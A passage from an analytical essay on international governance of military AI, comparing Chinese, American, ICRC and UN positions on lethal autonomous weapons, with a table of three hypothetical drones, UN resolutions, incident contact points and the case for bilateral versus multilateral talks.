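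China may have left because the texts became more specific. The Seoul blueprint contained the broad allied wording on human control of nuclear weapons, and two months later in Lima China accepted only the narrower sentence about the decision to use them. But the blueprint also covered many other issues, so the nuclear wording may not have been the obstacle. Specificity seems a weaker explanation for the United States, which signed the more specific text in Seoul and refused to sign in Spain after a change of president.

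### Which weapons China would ban

China set out its general position in a paper for the convention's previous review conference, in December 2021. China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. In its arms-control white paper of November 2025, it again called for caution and for a central UN role.

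Both aims suit Beijing. A promise not to seek absolute advantage most restricts whichever country is ahead, and at the UN China can appeal to many developing countries that distrust American rules. UN debates also don't require the Chinese military to meet with the Pentagon and explain its systems, which it twice refused to do. China's warnings may still be sincere, since a government that fears falling behind also has good reason to fear escalation.

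Another paper, from 2022, divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has the five features from China's 2018 paper. It is lethal, runs its whole mission without human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can teach itself unexpected behaviour. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if people can suspend it at any time.

Three imaginary drones best illustrate how this position differs from others. The first targets tanks and can be recalled. The second can also be recalled, but it targets soldiers by their body shape. The third can't be recalled, changes its behaviour as it learns, and can't tell soldiers from civilians.

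| Drone | Experts' text of 2026 | Ban the ICRC wants | China's 2022 paper | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts tanks, obeys recall | Counts as a LAWS; existing law applies | Restrictions, no ban | Acceptable | Possible after review |
| Hunts soldiers, obeys recall | Counts as a LAWS; existing law applies | Banned, as it targets people | Apparently acceptable | Possible after review |
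| Ignores recall, learns, attacks anyone | Counts as a LAWS; already unlawful | Banned, as it is unpredictable | Unacceptable | Fails the design rules |

China's category clearly covers only the third drone, which a military would have good reason to reject because it could attack its own troops. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, a drone that ignored recall but could tell soldiers from civilians might still be allowed. A binding ban on that category would therefore require China to give up very little. Although Beijing and Washington vote differently, in practice they would permit much the same weapons. They disagree mainly about whether a treaty should forbid the rest.

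### Beyond weapons that fire by themselves

The experts' description of a LAWS leaves out cases in which the person planning an attack chooses the specific target and the time. It therefore leaves out most decision-support software, including programs that recommend targets for an officer to approve. The Geneva talks would not cover a commander who accepts hundreds of such recommendations a day without checking them.

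In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed, and asked the secretary-general to collect states' views. Russia and North Korea voted against it. A second resolution followed a year later, in the same session as the vote on nuclear command, and set up informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. Pearson calls it "a significant political signal" but acknowledges that it is not binding. Officials can use the exchanges to compare how they supervise decision-support software, but states are not required to change their practices as a result.

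### What these forums could add

None of these multilateral efforts can replace a crisis line, which needs particular officials in two capitals who know each other's procedures. The UN can help a government find whom to call. In May 2024 its members launched a directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, and more than 100 states have joined. States could add contacts for AI incidents with little extra work. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach through a public mailbox. A company could not use such a directory itself, but its government could pass on its warning.

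Confidence-building suits a large forum better. States could publish how they review new weapons or describe what their uncrewed boats do after losing contact, similar to the measures UNIDIR has collected. The American declaration already contains promises of this kind, but it mostly reassures countries that were not afraid of each other. France has little need of an American promise to test drones properly, and China, which might value one, is outside the arrangement.

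The convention has also done some technical coordination, almost as a by-product. The United States, Russia and China are all members, and the experts worked by consensus, so in September all three let the same description of a LAWS pass. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) limits the description to those talks, and none of the three has to use it elsewhere. Still, it gives Washington and Beijing a shared starting point that their separate glossaries did not. The declaration's endorsers did more practical work by setting up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, but again without the rivals who most need to compare methods.

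### Should the great powers go first?

Many people who work on US-Chinese relations would begin with talks between the two governments. Their forces meet at close range, and a war between them would be worse than almost any other. Two delegations can also agree on a procedure far more easily than 128 can, and they can discuss matters that neither would raise in front of a hundred others. A UN treaty that both governments ignored would do nothing to prevent the accidents that could bring them into conflict.

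Khaama Press reports that weapons with autonomous functions have already raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. People there have no part in talks between Washington and Beijing, and a bilateral agreement could easily protect the two powers from each other without protecting anyone else. Bilateral talks have also been slow, and more than two years after the Geneva meeting, the public still knows of no procedure for sending an AI alert.

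Naval agreements haven't followed a strict order from bilateral to multilateral or the reverse. The Incidents at Sea Agreement began between two rivals, and other NATO countries then copied it. The code for unplanned encounters began with a group of navies, and the United States and China then used it in the memorandum they signed later in 2014. Neither power had to accept the other's draft, which may have made agreement easier.

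Crisis lines should not wait for the UN, because two governments can set one up whenever they choose. Rules for how uncrewed craft behave, however, also affect people from other countries who use the same waters. In 2016, China seized an American underwater glider in waters where Filipinos fish. If the American and Chinese navies agreed to keep their drone boats a mile from each other's warships, the rule would not protect a fishing crew nearby unless it also covered fishing boats.
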